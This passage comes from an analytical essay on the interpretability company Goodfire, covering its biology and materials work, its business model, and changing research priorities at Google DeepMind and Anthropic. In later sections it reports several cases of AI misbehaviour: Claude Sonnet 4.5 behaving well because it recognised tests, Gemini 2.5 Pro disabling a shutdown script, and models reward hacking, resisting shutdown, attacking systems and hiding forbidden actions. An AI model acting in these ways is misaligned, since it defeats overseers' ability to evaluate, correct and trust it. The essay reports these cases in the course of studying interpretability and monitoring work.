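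McGrath responds to the third premise by proposing to train with one set of tools and test with another. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as SAEs, while a final test can use slower, more compute-intensive ones, including AI agents that spend a long time investigating a model. None of these experiments tried that. Wehner and Fritz's held-out probes came closest, but they were the same kind of tool as the probe used for training. Goodfire acknowledges that tools built on a shared assumption, such as superposition, might fail together, and that any such scheme would need extensive testing before a developer used it on a frontier model.

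## Extracting scientific knowledge from specialised models

With scientific models, Goodfire mostly tries to learn something from the model that people don't know yet. This differs from intentional design, which uses what people know about a model to change it.

If a model predicts well by using a pattern that no scientist has described, researchers can look for the internal features the prediction depends on and work out what those features measure. If they succeed, they can state the pattern in ordinary terms, such as "patients have more short DNA fragments in their blood", and test it on new data without the model.

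Accounts of this work tend to merge three claims. A model may encode a fact scientists already know, which researchers can check against existing records. It may reveal a correlation nobody had described, which they have to check on new patients or samples. The correlation may also be causal, but showing this usually takes an experiment that changes something in the body or the laboratory.

Ablation is an experiment on the network only. Switching off a feature can show that the model's diagnosis depends on fragment length, but not why patients' fragments differ in length, which is a question about the disease.

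Good predictions don't require a grasp of causes either. Researchers have found that protein language models contain information about which parts of a folded protein touch. *InterPLM* (2024) cites evidence that these models mostly store coevolution, the tendency of some positions in a protein to mutate together, instead of learning the physics of proteins, though it treats how they do so as an open question. Interpreting such a model might therefore reveal only evolutionary statistics.

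### Known biology in a DNA model

Scientists at the Arc Institute and the chipmaker NVIDIA trained Evo 2 on genomes from every domain of life to predict the next letter of a DNA sequence. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a post marking the model's publication in *Nature* in March 2026, lists Goodfire as a collaborator. Goodfire trained an SAE on the model's activations and interpreted its features.

With Llama, Goodfire had asked a language model to describe the text that activated each feature. That is harder when the text is a long run of A, C, G and T, so the researchers instead started from a known biological concept and looked for features that were more active in DNA containing it than in other DNA. Mukherjee, who wrote a blog post about the method, calls it "concept-first".

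Goodfire reported features for exons and introns, the stretches of a gene that a cell keeps or cuts out before making a protein, as well as for the boundaries between them and the local shapes that proteins fold into. The exon and intron features also worked on woolly mammoth DNA, which was absent from the training data. Another feature responded to prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. It responded even to scrambled copies of the viral snippets that bacteria store for immune defence, so it was probably not just responding to viral sequences the model had memorised.

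All of this, along with the tree of life that Goodfire found in Evo 2's activations, supports the claim that the model encodes known facts. Recovering known biology is a sensible way to test the method because a bad feature won't match existing records, but a discovery has no record to match. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer*, a website for browsing the features, ranks them by how accurately they pick out known concepts, so a feature for something unknown would rank low or be missing.

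Even a feature for a known concept can look better on selected examples than it does in general. *LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the prophage feature on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages. The feature fired cleanly in the right places in some genomes, but was noisy or fired in the wrong places in others. Predictions were scored with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. The feature scored 0.636, an ordinary classifier on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and the best conventional tool scored about 0.79. The feature's score is respectable because the SAE learned it without labels, but a microbiologist looking for prophages would do better with the conventional tool.

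Scoring against known answers can also count a discovery as a mistake. Lindsey and colleagues tested DNA models that flagged 305 regions not listed as prophages in the reference data. The researchers reviewed these by hand and judged 22 to be likely prophages and 92 to be possible ones. The other 191 were weak signals, other kinds of mobile DNA or probably not viral.

Goodfire's later work on Evo 2, with the Mayo Clinic, is closer to medical use and concerns genetic variants, the small differences in DNA that sometimes cause disease. In *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions*, a probe on Evo 2's activations ranked a random harmful variant above a random harmless one 99.7% of the time, across 839,000 variants in the public database ClinVar. Further probes estimated which known biological functions each variant disrupts, such as the removal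 of introns, and a language model turned the results into a written explanation.

A language model also graded these explanations for 154 well-documented variants. They averaged 3.8 out of 5, against 2.8 when the explainer had only basic information about the variant. So the probes added something useful, but Goodfire acknowledges that they can only detect mechanisms biologists have already named. About 2 million variants in ClinVar have no settled classification, and these are the ones doctors most need help with. The 99.7% figure comes from variants that do have one, and performance may be worse where the evidence is thinner. Goodfire describes the explanations as hypotheses that need experiments.

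### From a blood test to eleven measurements

The Alzheimer's study is Goodfire's best candidate for a new correlation. It uses cell-free DNA, the fragments that dying cells release into the blood. Their most common length is 167 base pairs, or letters, according to the review *Considering Biomarkers of Neurodegeneration in Alzheimer’s Disease*. Roughly that much DNA wraps around one nucleosome, the protein spool that cells use to pack it. Fragment lengths therefore reflect how a cell packed its DNA. They also reflect how the cell died.

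Prima Mente trained a 7-billion-parameter model called Pleiades on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA data. Each token stood for either a letter or a methyl group, a chemical tag that helps control whether a gene is active. To detect Alzheimer's, the company used blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had a clinical diagnosis, and the two groups were well matched for age and sex. Prima Mente selected DNA fragments from parts of the genome where methylation differs between relevant cell types and ran them through Pleiades. A second network combined the results into a summary of each region, and then into a prediction for each person.

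In January 2026, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* described how the two companies investigated what that prediction relied on. Probes on Pleiades's last layer recovered a fragment's methylation and length accurately, but its position in the genome less well. A probe can detect information that a model never uses, so the researchers also trained an SAE on the layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance. All nine correlated strongly with fragment length, although the researchers had expected methylation to matter most.

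They also found that activations for fragments of increasing length form a U-shaped curve with a distinctive bend near 167 base pairs, which would fit a model that treats the nucleosome's length as special. However, Goodfire calls the curvature there a minimum in one passage and a peak in another, so the shape of the curve is weak evidence until someone resolves the contradiction.

The researchers then tested fragment length without the network. They calculated seven measures of length, such as the median and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions. This gave 7 × 354 = 2,478 candidate measurements for only 81 people, so many would separate patients from controls by luck. To guard against this, they repeated the selection on 100 random resamples of the 81 people and kept the eleven measurements chosen in at least 90 of them. The final classifier has the same form as a linear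 probe but uses these blood measurements instead of activations, so anyone can see which ones raise the estimated probability of Alzheimer's. Resampling reduces the risk of choosing measurements by luck but can't remove it, since every resample comes from the same 81 people.

The stronger check used 25 people from a separate group, OPTIMA. The researchers built comparable classifiers from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the DNA came from, the two kinds of signal reported in earlier studies. Each score below is the chance that a classifier ranks a random patient above a random person without the disease.

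| Measurements used | Score on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

If 12 of the 25 had Alzheimer's, there would be 12 × 13 = 156 patient-control pairs, and a score of 0.78 would mean ranking about 122 of them correctly. The interval for fragment length lies above 0.5, so the signal is probably better than chance, but it could be anything from barely useful to excellent.

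Goodfire concludes that fragment length generalises better than the earlier kinds of biomarker. Its scores are higher, but the intervals overlap considerably. Goodfire also compared it with classifiers it had built itself, using one procedure and one small group, rather than with the tests that earlier researchers published. The study therefore offers only tentative support for a new correlation.

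### Other explanations for the signal

The correlation may be less new than Goodfire suggests. The 2025 review *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* describes an earlier exploratory study in which Alzheimer's patients had significantly less DNA at two of the usual lengths, about 166 and 500 base pairs. Goodfire wrote that existing research had not linked the disease to fragment length. Its narrower claim, that nobody had systematically applied fragment analysis to Alzheimer's, is easier to defend.

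Another study, *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer’s Disease*, found no statistically significant difference in overall length, with a median of 167 base pairs in 35 patients and 165 in 35 controls. Lengths can differ in particular regions while the overall median stays the same, so this doesn't contradict Goodfire's result. But it suggests that any useful signal is in the regional detail, where a search through 2,478 measurements is also most likely to turn up a coincidence.

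Fragment length also changes for reasons unrelated to the brain. The same 2025 review reports that the share of short fragments rises half an hour after a meal and falls after two hours. *Evaluation of pre-analytical factors affecting plasma DNA analysis* compared seven kits for extracting DNA from blood and found that fragment size varied significantly between them. Fragments were also shorter in freshly processed samples than in archived ones. Any of these factors could be mistaken for a sign of disease if it differed between patients and controls, for example if patients gave blood after breakfast and controls gave it before.

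Goodfire guarded against such effects by ranking the regions within each person by fragment length instead of using absolute lengths. If a kit shortens every fragment by five base pairs, the ranks stay the same. Ranking does not help when a disturbance affects some regions more than others. The result on OPTIMA is better evidence, since those samples may have been processed differently, but a confounder common to both groups would affect that result too.

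The researchers also tried the classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, and it scored 0.51, about the same as guessing. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's. It might be, but a classifier can also fail on a new dataset because the samples were different. A clearer test would include patients with each disease, with all the blood collected and processed in the same way. It should also include other conditions, since *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* found unusual fragment lengths after strokes.

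Nobody has shown what causes the correlation. Goodfire says that interpretability identifies what drives the model's predictions, but can't establish whether that reflects the disease or the way people collected the data. A diagnostic test could work without an explanation, provided the correlation holds up in enough patients, but a treatment could not. If short fragments are only debris from dying cells, changing their length would do nothing for the patient.

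Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, written for prospective customers, says the biomarkers are undergoing experimental validation. The trade magazine GEN reports that Prima Mente is using Pleiades in a clinical study called SANDBOX at 15 sites in the UK. Good results there would support the full model's diagnoses, but not necessarily the explanation based on fragment length.

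A new test would also have to compete with existing ones. Global Neurology Academy's *PrecivityAD2 APS2 Shows 91% Accuracy vs Amyloid PET* (2026) reports that an existing blood test agreed with brain scans for amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's, about 91% of the time. That figure measures agreement with scans, so it isn't directly comparable with a score of 0.78 measured against diagnoses. Still, a fragment-length test would have to be cheaper, detect the disease earlier or add information that existing tests lack.

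### A probe that guides a search for materials

Goodfire's work with the materials company Radical AI produced better candidate materials but did not identify a new scientific pattern. The two companies used MatterGen, a diffusion model that generates crystal structures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They aimed for a band gap of 4 to 6 electronvolts. The band gap is the energy an electron needs to move freely through a material, and it largely determines how the material behaves in electronics.

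A version of MatterGen adapted for this purpose hit the target with only 15% of its candidates. Researchers also want a candidate to be stable, different from the others in its batch and absent from the training data. According to Goodfire's *Using Self-Correcting Search to Accelerate Materials Discovery*, 6.5% met all of these conditions.

Pushing MatterGen harder towards the target makes it produce the same few materials repeatedly. Goodfire instead trained a probe to predict the finished material's band gap from MatterGen's activations while the structure was still taking shape. At each step, the program accepts a proposed change if the probe predicts a better band gap. It sometimes accepts a change with a worse prediction, but less often the worse the prediction is. This lets the search pass through a poor intermediate structure on the way to a good one.

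The method produced about 30% more usable candidates, a relative increase that would raise 65 in every 1,000 to about 85. Goodfire also gives the gain as 27%, which would raise the number to about 83, and one chart caption puts the baseline at about 10% instead of 6.5%. The improvement held at every strength of targeting the researchers tried. A buyer would want to know how many candidates ordinary MatterGen could produce with the same amount of computing, because rejected steps use computing too.

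These candidates are computed, the values for their properties are approximate, and Goodfire does not report that anyone has made one. The result shows that MatterGen's activations contain information about a property that physicists already know how to calculate. It doesn't reveal a new relationship between structure and band gap, let alone a cause. In Goodfire's *Partnering with Radical AI to Advance Materials Science with Interpretability*, which announced their collaboration, the companies hoped to extract the physical principles that such models learn and spoke of "bridging the gap between correlation and causation". The search makes the model more useful but doesn't extract those principles.

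### What a scientific customer pays for

Prima Mente had a model that seemed to work and thousands of possible biomarkers, and it had to decide which ones were worth testing in its laboratory. It didn't need a general theory of neural networks or a reusable tool to do this. If testing one candidate cost $10,000, testing all 2,478 measurements would cost about $25 million, and testing eleven would cost $110,000. Nobody would test them all, but a company can estimate what a shorter list is worth if it is likely to include the right candidates.

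Such a project is simpler when the company owns the model. Prima Mente built Pleiades on its own data, which *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* describes as an "extensive proprietary dataset", so it could give Goodfire's researchers the weights and the data without asking another developer. It also runs its own laboratory and clinical trials, so it can test whether a biomarker they find is valid and, if it is, use it in a product. A bank or a software company, by contrast, may never learn whether an explanation of its chatbot was right.

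The value of the materials result is less obvious, because software already discards most unusable candidates before they reach a laboratory. A 30% gain therefore saves computing more directly than experiments. It matters most to a company whose laboratory would otherwise run short of good candidates.

On its *Life Sciences* page for prospective customers, Goodfire promises to "confirm whether predictions rely on real biological structure" or on artefacts in the data. This goes further than the Alzheimer's study, in which Goodfire said its methods could not settle that question. Identifying the features a model relies on is still useful. If a model's main feature tracked which hospital took the sample, a scientist would recognise the fault at once, much as the students recognised that the husky classifier was relying on snow. Fragment length is harder to interpret because it could be either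 biology or an artefact, and the customer still has to do an experiment to find out which.

The market for this work may be small, since few organisations train large scientific models of their own. The work also takes a lot of skilled labour. Goodfire's researchers joined Prima Mente's team and built several analyses around one model's unusual design. They could reuse the SAE software and some of the methods on the next project, but the scientific finding applied only to one disease and one kind of data.

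## Why research came before a settled product, and what changed

Most software startups look early for something they can sell many times, but Goodfire cannot easily repeat a project like the one with Prima Mente. Goodfire launched its first product six months after its founding, so it did not simply spend its investors' money on research and leave the product for later. It then withdrew the original version, worked closely with selected customers, and launched a second product in which AI agents do much of the work.

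### From Ember to Silico

Goodfire launched Ember on 23 December 2024. It let developers run Llama 3.3 70B or Llama 3.1 8B, see which SAE features were active and turn them up or down. Goodfire suggested using it to resist jailbreaks, with a program that would turn up the model's refusal feature whenever it detected the pattern of a jailbreak. Goodfire reported that this made the model much harder to jailbreak without making it slower, more expensive or less capable. Goodfire also built a small decision tree that classified the sentiment of financial text with 75% accuracy, using three features that included "gradual improvement" and "business expansion".

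These examples demonstrated what Ember could do but gave developers little reason to buy it. A developer who wants to classify financial text can ask a language model to do it, and Goodfire's announcement included no accuracy figure for that alternative. Ember was also hard to use well. Goodfire acknowledged that it was difficult to find the right features and strengths in a model as large as Llama 3.3 70B, and added Auto Steer, a mode that suggested them from a short prompt.

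By April 2025, Goodfire was describing Ember as a general-purpose platform for many kinds of model. Its next public demonstration, Paint with Ember, let people paint a dragon or a pyramid onto part of a canvas by changing an image model's activations. The original API closed in February 2026. By then Goodfire was using what it called a "model design environment" for its own research and sharing it with selected customers. Silico, the product it launched next, had also begun as an internal tool.

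| Date | What Goodfire did |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Released its first SAE as a research preview |
| December 2024 | Launched Ember |
| April 2025 | Raised $50 million and promised heavy spending on research |
| July to September 2025 | Announced partnerships in materials science and genomic medicine |
| October 2025 | Reported on Rakuten's detector for personal data |
| February 2026 | Retired the original API and looked for a few "design partners" |
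| April 2026 | Opened early access to Silico, on the 30th |

Goodfire seems to have alternated between research and product work rather than delayed its products, and the founders have described it similarly. In 2025 Ho told Sequoia Capital that the first real-world applications were "already out there". In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a Cognitive Revolution interview from the same year, Balsam wanted to learn as much as possible with the existing tools while working on better ones. Myra Deng, the head of product, said in Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* that the company had from the beginning asked customers and researchers at other laboratories what wasn't working in machine learning, and had chosen its research partly on that basis.

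When Goodfire announced its April 2025 funding round, it said it was investing significantly in research because nobody understood how AI models fail. But Menlo Ventures, one of the investors, wrote in *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* that Goodfire "isn't just a research lab" and praised its progress in turning Ember into a business.

Goodfire put off building a product that customers could use for serious work without its researchers. In the sixteen months between Ember and Silico, it mainly offered large customers custom engagements, in which its research engineers worked on the customer's model. An engagement can easily cost seven figures, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

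### Whether it made sense to wait

A company can justify putting research first if a better product later is worth more than the sales it gives up now. Suppose that a thorough understanding of neural networks would be worth $20 billion, that a startup has a 10% chance of reaching it with the money it has raised, and that it could keep 10% of the value. The expected return is

$20 billion × 0.1 × 0.1 = $200 million

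which is about what Goodfire's investors have put in. If any one of these guesses is twice too high, they lose half their money on average. The argument also assumes that the company could not do nearly as well by selling what it already has.

Goodfire's founders have acknowledged the limits of their existing methods. Ho told Sequoia that they hadn't yet "cracked" edits precise enough to produce a new model without unintended side effects. Balsam said that training an SAE on a customer's model is only the start, because someone still has to use it to find things out. McGrath compared the field to the period when people who wanted a microscope had to make their own lenses. A customer with no interpretability researchers on staff wouldn't get much use out of such tools.

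But Balsam also said that existing tools were already powerful enough to be useful, and Rakuten's detector supports this. Because the methods were useful but too laborious to sell widely in 2025, it made sense to charge a lot for a few projects, as Goodfire did.

It is harder to say how much more a deeper understanding would be worth. Balsam pointed out that general methods often look worse than specialised ones until suddenly they look better. For years, language models trained on huge amounts of raw text did worse than models built for one task. If interpretability follows the same path, the disappointing results from SAEs are a poor guide to what a mature method could do. Ho's comparison with the steam engine also suggests a large reward, but in that case the product came before the science. Steam engines had been in commercial use for over a century when Sadi Carnot published the founding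 work on thermodynamics in 1824.

There is also evidence that a partial understanding can be enough. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with its developers' intentions) and found a rate of 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Nanda and colleagues recount that when a team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The team had found this direction using a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did no better, despite years of work on them, and the team had only a very incomplete understanding of the model's internals.

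This case shows that a simple method can solve an urgent problem for an important customer, which leaves less for a more expensive method to add. But it is only one case, and it doesn't limit what a full understanding of a model would be worth.

A company as small as Goodfire can afford to try many ideas. McGrath said in 2025 that the company could not have spent a million dollars productively on training a single interpretability tool. The field lacked ideas more than computing power. Goodfire had just over 40 employees in February 2026, according to Latent Space. If each cost $500,000 a year, $200 million would cover them for about ten years, though hiring and computing would shorten that considerably.

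Funding allows research to continue but does not guarantee results by a given date. Ho predicted that researchers would "figure it all out" in 2028, but added that this might require a new conception of what happens inside a model, not just more features and circuits. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team and helped found the field, is much less hopeful. According to the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI models are thinking.

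Nanda's team doubts that anyone can soon reverse-engineer a whole network, for three reasons. The error in SAE reconstructions shows no sign of disappearing. Models also partly repair themselves after an ablation, which can make an important part look unimportant. Finally, much of what matters in current models happens over many steps of writing, using tools and reading the results, whereas most interpretability methods explain how a model produces a single token. Goodfire's later evidence about readable neurons may help with the first problem, since reading neurons requires no reconstruction, but it doesn't remove the other two.

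### Who gets the benefit of basic research

Even if Goodfire makes the discovery it hopes for, other companies might profit from it more. The economist Richard Nelson argued in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) that nobody can predict what basic research will produce, so the results are often most useful to someone other than the company that paid for them. He thought companies with many different products were most likely to benefit, because they could probably use a discovery somewhere.

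In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow added that knowledge is awkward to sell because a buyer can't tell what information is worth without seeing it, and after seeing it no longer needs to pay. Research is also risky, and companies avoid risks that would be worth taking for society. Both economists concluded that a competitive market would fund too little basic research.

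Goodfire has most of the disadvantages they describe. It has published many of its methods and given away its SAEs for Llama and DeepSeek R1, so any developer can use them. A company like Google could use a discovery about neural networks to improve its search engine, chatbot and robots, but Goodfire sells no large models of its own. Venture capital helps with the risk, since a fund that backs many startups can survive the failure of most of them, but it doesn't stop others from copying the results.

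Ho's case for independence is that an interpretability team inside a large developer mostly studies that developer's models, whereas Goodfire works with language, images, video and genomes, and with many different model designs. If it learns something from a DNA model that helps with a language model, it can sell that insight to both kinds of customer. This gives Goodfire some of the breadth that Nelson thought a company needed, although it has to win each customer first.

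Nathan Rosenberg's *Why Do Firms Do Basic Research (With Their Own Money)?* (1990) gives several reasons why some companies fund basic research anyway. A company that discovers something first may earn a lot before its competitors catch up, even without a patent. Companies also need their own active researchers to understand and use what others publish. Basic research often begins as a by-product of practical work. In the early 1930s, for example, Karl Jansky of Bell Labs was looking for the source of static on transatlantic radio calls when he found radio waves coming from the Milky Way.

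These reasons fit Goodfire fairly well. It has attracted several well-known researchers who might not have joined a company that only built software, including Cammarata and Lee Sharkey, an early developer of SAEs for language models. Its customers also supply problems and models to study. When Goodfire announced its February 2026 funding, it listed "empirical feedback from working on real models" among the benefits of commercial work.

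But Rosenberg was mainly explaining the behaviour of large, established companies that could pay for research out of their profits. Goodfire depends on investors, who benefit from its being first only if it has a product to sell before others catch up, or if a larger company buys it. OpenAI has reportedly considered buying Goodfire.

Arrow's problem also affects how a research company should charge. A customer can't know what an explanation of its model's failure is worth until it has the explanation, and many investigations will find nothing useful. Selling an expert's time or software for investigating is easier than selling the explanations themselves.

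### What AI agents changed

Silico has three main parts. The first is a collection of Goodfire's interpretability methods. The second is an AI agent, which Goodfire calls a "model neuroscientist", that plans experiments with these methods, runs them and returns the results. The third is a shared workspace for training and debugging models, built on the infrastructure Goodfire uses for very large models. Silico also manages the GPU clusters that run the experiments.

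Goodfire proposes using Silico to see whether a model's predictions rest on real patterns or on quirks in the data. Silico would also run a general "health check" for faults such as undertraining, bottlenecks that block information, and features that have collapsed into one another. A company could then change the training data, the training objective or the model's design.

A bank might fine-tune a model to answer customers' questions and find that it now refuses harmless ones. An engineer could ask the agent why. The agent might run the old and new versions on the same questions, record their activations and look for features that had become more active. It could then turn those features down to see whether the refusals stopped, and search the training data for the examples that had strengthened the features. Each step uses a method Goodfire had already developed, but previously one of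 its engineers would have had to choose the steps, write the code and interpret the results.

Ho credits AI agents with making it possible to turn these methods into a product that customers could use on their own, and Goodfire's earlier statements support this. In the 2025 interview, McGrath called the usual way of labelling features "a little primitive", because it relied only on examples of text that activated them. A human researcher would also steer the feature, look at what fed into it and follow its effects through later layers. McGrath said the best models couldn't yet do this, but thought they might only need better supporting software.

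By October 2025, Goodfire had published lessons from using agents in its own research. A year later, agents were running experiments on individual neurons and writing the descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested.

If Ho is right, the main obstacle to a product was the cost of skilled labour, and other companies did much to remove it by building better general-purpose models. This weakens the argument that the product had to wait for a deeper understanding of neural networks. Some of the research was necessary because an agent needs good methods to work with, and *Predictive Data Debugging*, for instance, only appeared in June 2026. But a competitor can use the same agents, and much of Goodfire's research is public. Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent to choose neurons for safety tasks without using Silico. Goodfire has not published a comparison of Silico with an ordinary coding agent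 using free interpretability software, which a buyer would want to see.

Agents also make it easier to produce wrong explanations. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of explanations that passed the usual causal tests in very small networks. An agent that finds one of them and stops could give the customer a convincing report about a mechanism the model doesn't use. In a custom engagement, the customer pays partly for a specialist who knows when to distrust a result. The Cognitive Revolution lists "research taste" among the kinds of expertise Silico makes available, but taste is probably the hardest kind to put into software.

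The price for business customers is $1,000 a month per user, or $12,000 a year. A $1 million engagement therefore costs as much as a year's access for about 83 users.

| Purchase | Cost for a year |
|---|---|
| One Silico seat | $12,000 |
| Ten Silico seats | $120,000 |
| One engagement at the bottom of the seven-figure range | $1,000,000 |

The Cognitive Revolution describes this as a difference of two orders of magnitude, which is about right for one seat. A team of ten would pay roughly an eighth of the engagement's price. Unlike the engagement, a seat also requires the customer to supply someone who can ask good questions and judge the answers, and that person's salary will probably be far higher than the fee.

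Goodfire's low prices mean it needs many users. Ho thought fewer than 150 people were working on interpretability full time in 2025. If 150 people bought seats, Goodfire would earn $1.8 million a year, less than it could get from two large engagements. If investors valued the company at 20 times its annual revenue, it would have to sell about 5,200 seats, bringing in $62.5 million a year, to be worth $1.25 billion. Most of the buyers would have to be engineers who train or adapt models but have never done interpretability research, and few of them could use Silico without the agent.

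Goodfire has taken other steps to attract such customers. In May 2026 it announced a SOC 2 Type II certification, an outside audit of security practices that large companies often require from software suppliers. It also plans lower prices and grants for safety researchers, who can rarely spend $12,000 a year on a tool. Alongside its software, Goodfire still offers to work directly with companies that train large models, and it can build what it learns on those projects into Silico.

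### How Google DeepMind and Anthropic changed course

The interpretability teams at the large developers don't have to find customers, but they too have moved away from trying to understand whole networks. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had given up the goal of complete reverse engineering. It would instead work on problems it considered important for making advanced AI go well, and judge its methods by whether they helped.

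One reason was the team's disappointment with SAEs, on which it had spent much of 2024. It had measured success by how accurately SAEs could reconstruct activations with few features. In hindsight, the team thought it had learned very little from this measure, since nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful. It learned much more from tests on practical tasks, such as the comparison in which linear probes beat SAE features at detecting harmful requests. The team still considers SAEs good for finding things nobody has thought to look for.

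The other reason was that models had become more interesting to study. They now recognise tests, exploit flaws in their training and sometimes resist being shut down, so researchers don't have to wait for future systems to study these behaviours. The team also thinks advanced AI could arrive within two to five years, and gives extra weight to work that would be useful by then.

The researchers now check their work against "proxy tasks", measurable problems that stand in for the real goal. They start some projects with such a task. In others they follow their curiosity for a limited time, then look for a task to test what they have found. Either way, they try the simplest methods first. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems, which looked like a desire for self-preservation. The researchers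 were able to investigate this without examining the model's activations. They read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

That result should worry a company that sells access to activations. The easiest method, reading and editing text, produced a good explanation, and any customer could have used it. But it worked because the model wrote down its reasoning, and models now do this less reliably.

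A commenter on the announcement thought Google DeepMind's team had drawn the wrong conclusion, arguing that the most important scientific advances come from curiosity and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but they think too many in the field already do, because they enjoy it. They recommend checking after about two weeks whether an exploration is leading anywhere.

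The essay *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more specifically that the pragmatic approach compares interpretability methods, which take extra effort, with simpler methods that don't. The work that survives is then whatever did well in the comparison, which may not be what taught anyone the most. This is a real risk, but without such comparisons researchers can spend years improving a number that means little, as Google DeepMind's team believes it did with SAEs.

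Paying customers can quickly show Goodfire when a method is useless, but they reward whatever solves their immediate problem, whether or not it explains anything about the model.

Anthropic announced its own change in research priorities on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly tried to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, it had turned to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new ways of describing how models think at different levels of abstraction.

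Lindsey first cites need rather than disappointment. Developers can no longer rely as much on reading what models write, as AISI also found. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. To compensate, Anthropic wants tools that read activations directly.

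Claude and other models have also misbehaved in serious ways, for instance by attacking real computer systems and trying to hide actions they weren't allowed to take. After such an incident, Anthropic has to find out what the model was considering when it acted and explain the cause to the public. Lindsey's team has put a lot of work into these investigations while continuing its basic research on how models think and generalise from their training.

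The two teams therefore agree on current priorities but differ somewhat on how freely researchers should follow their curiosity. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey's team usually starts with an odd behaviour, tries many methods until it understands what is happening, and uses a measurable task only as a final check. They consider the team unusually good at this but advise most researchers to set stricter limits on their curiosity.

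These changes leave fewer large, well-funded groups working towards a complete account of a network, so Goodfire is more likely to be the first to find one if it exists. They also suggest that the developers best able to pay for a complete account currently want monitors and investigations more. Goodfire sells both, and its work on reward hacking and malicious use of Kimi K3 is close to what Lindsey describes. But a developer with its own interpretability team may prefer to do this work itself.

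### Two startups that made different choices

Guide Labs put research before a product more consistently than Goodfire did. Its co-founder Julius Adebayo led the 2018 sanity checks on saliency maps. The company trains models to be interpretable from the start instead of explaining existing ones. In February 2026 it released Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that passes its predictions through a layer of named concepts. Users can see which concepts contributed to an answer and turn them up or down.

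Guide Labs had to show that a model designed to be interpretable could work before it had anything to sell. If the approach succeeds at a larger scale, customers will get explanations without hiring a specialist, and the company will own the models that produce them. It would then keep more of the benefit of its research than it would by publishing tools for other people's models. But Nanda and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they saw no sign of interpretable designs becoming cheap enough for the most capable models, and a model with 8 billion parameters is too small to settle the question. Guide Labs also has to persuade customers to change models, whereas Goodfire can work on the ones they already have.

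Leap Laboratories, a British startup led by Jessica Rumbelow, began in 2023 with a plan to build a general interpretability tool that would work on any model. It later focused on scientific data. Its Discovery Engine trains models on a customer's dataset and uses interpretability to extract the patterns they have learned. Scientists receive a list of possible findings instead of an explanation of the model.

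This is close to what Goodfire did for Prima Mente, but the customer doesn't need to have built a large model of its own. Many more laboratories have a table of measurements than a model like Pleiades. The patterns still need testing on new data, and in a small dataset a simpler statistical method might find the same ones. Leap Laboratories narrowed the question it tried to answer, which let it build a product that requires no knowledge of neural networks, without waiting for anyone to understand large language models.

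## Selling understanding to the developers being studied

Guide Labs and Leap Laboratories interpret models they have trained themselves. Goodfire mostly works on other people's models, so its research depends on what the developers will share. A closed model's API usually returns little besides text, which rules out most of Goodfire's methods.

| What an outsider has | What it allows |
|---|---|
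| Text only | Behavioural tests, and scoring inputs with methods like LIME |
| Scores for every possible next token, before and after training | Amplifying what the training changed |
| Activations | Training probes and SAEs |
| The ability to edit activations during a run | Steering, ablation and activation patching |
| Weights | Calculating gradients, tracing circuits, comparing two versions neuron by neuron |
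| Training data and copies saved during training | Tracing a fault to particular examples and seeing when it appeared |

A developer can allow some of this without sharing its weights by running an outsider's code on its own computers and returning the results. But it has reasons to be careful, because even one list of activations reveals the width of the residual stream, and a large collection might help a competitor train an imitation of the model.

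Goodfire's published work on language models has mostly used Llama, Kimi, Qwen and Olmo, whose weights anyone can download. It could report that Kimi K3 was reward hacking without anyone's permission, but it needs OpenAI's consent to report anything similar about the inside of one of OpenAI's models.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that checking a finished model shortly before release is too late. The model might cause harm inside the company months earlier, and many risks depend on how well the company monitors its own use of the model, which outsiders can't see by testing the model alone. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, similarly recommends that evaluators work inside developers continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter.

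### OpenAI's pilot

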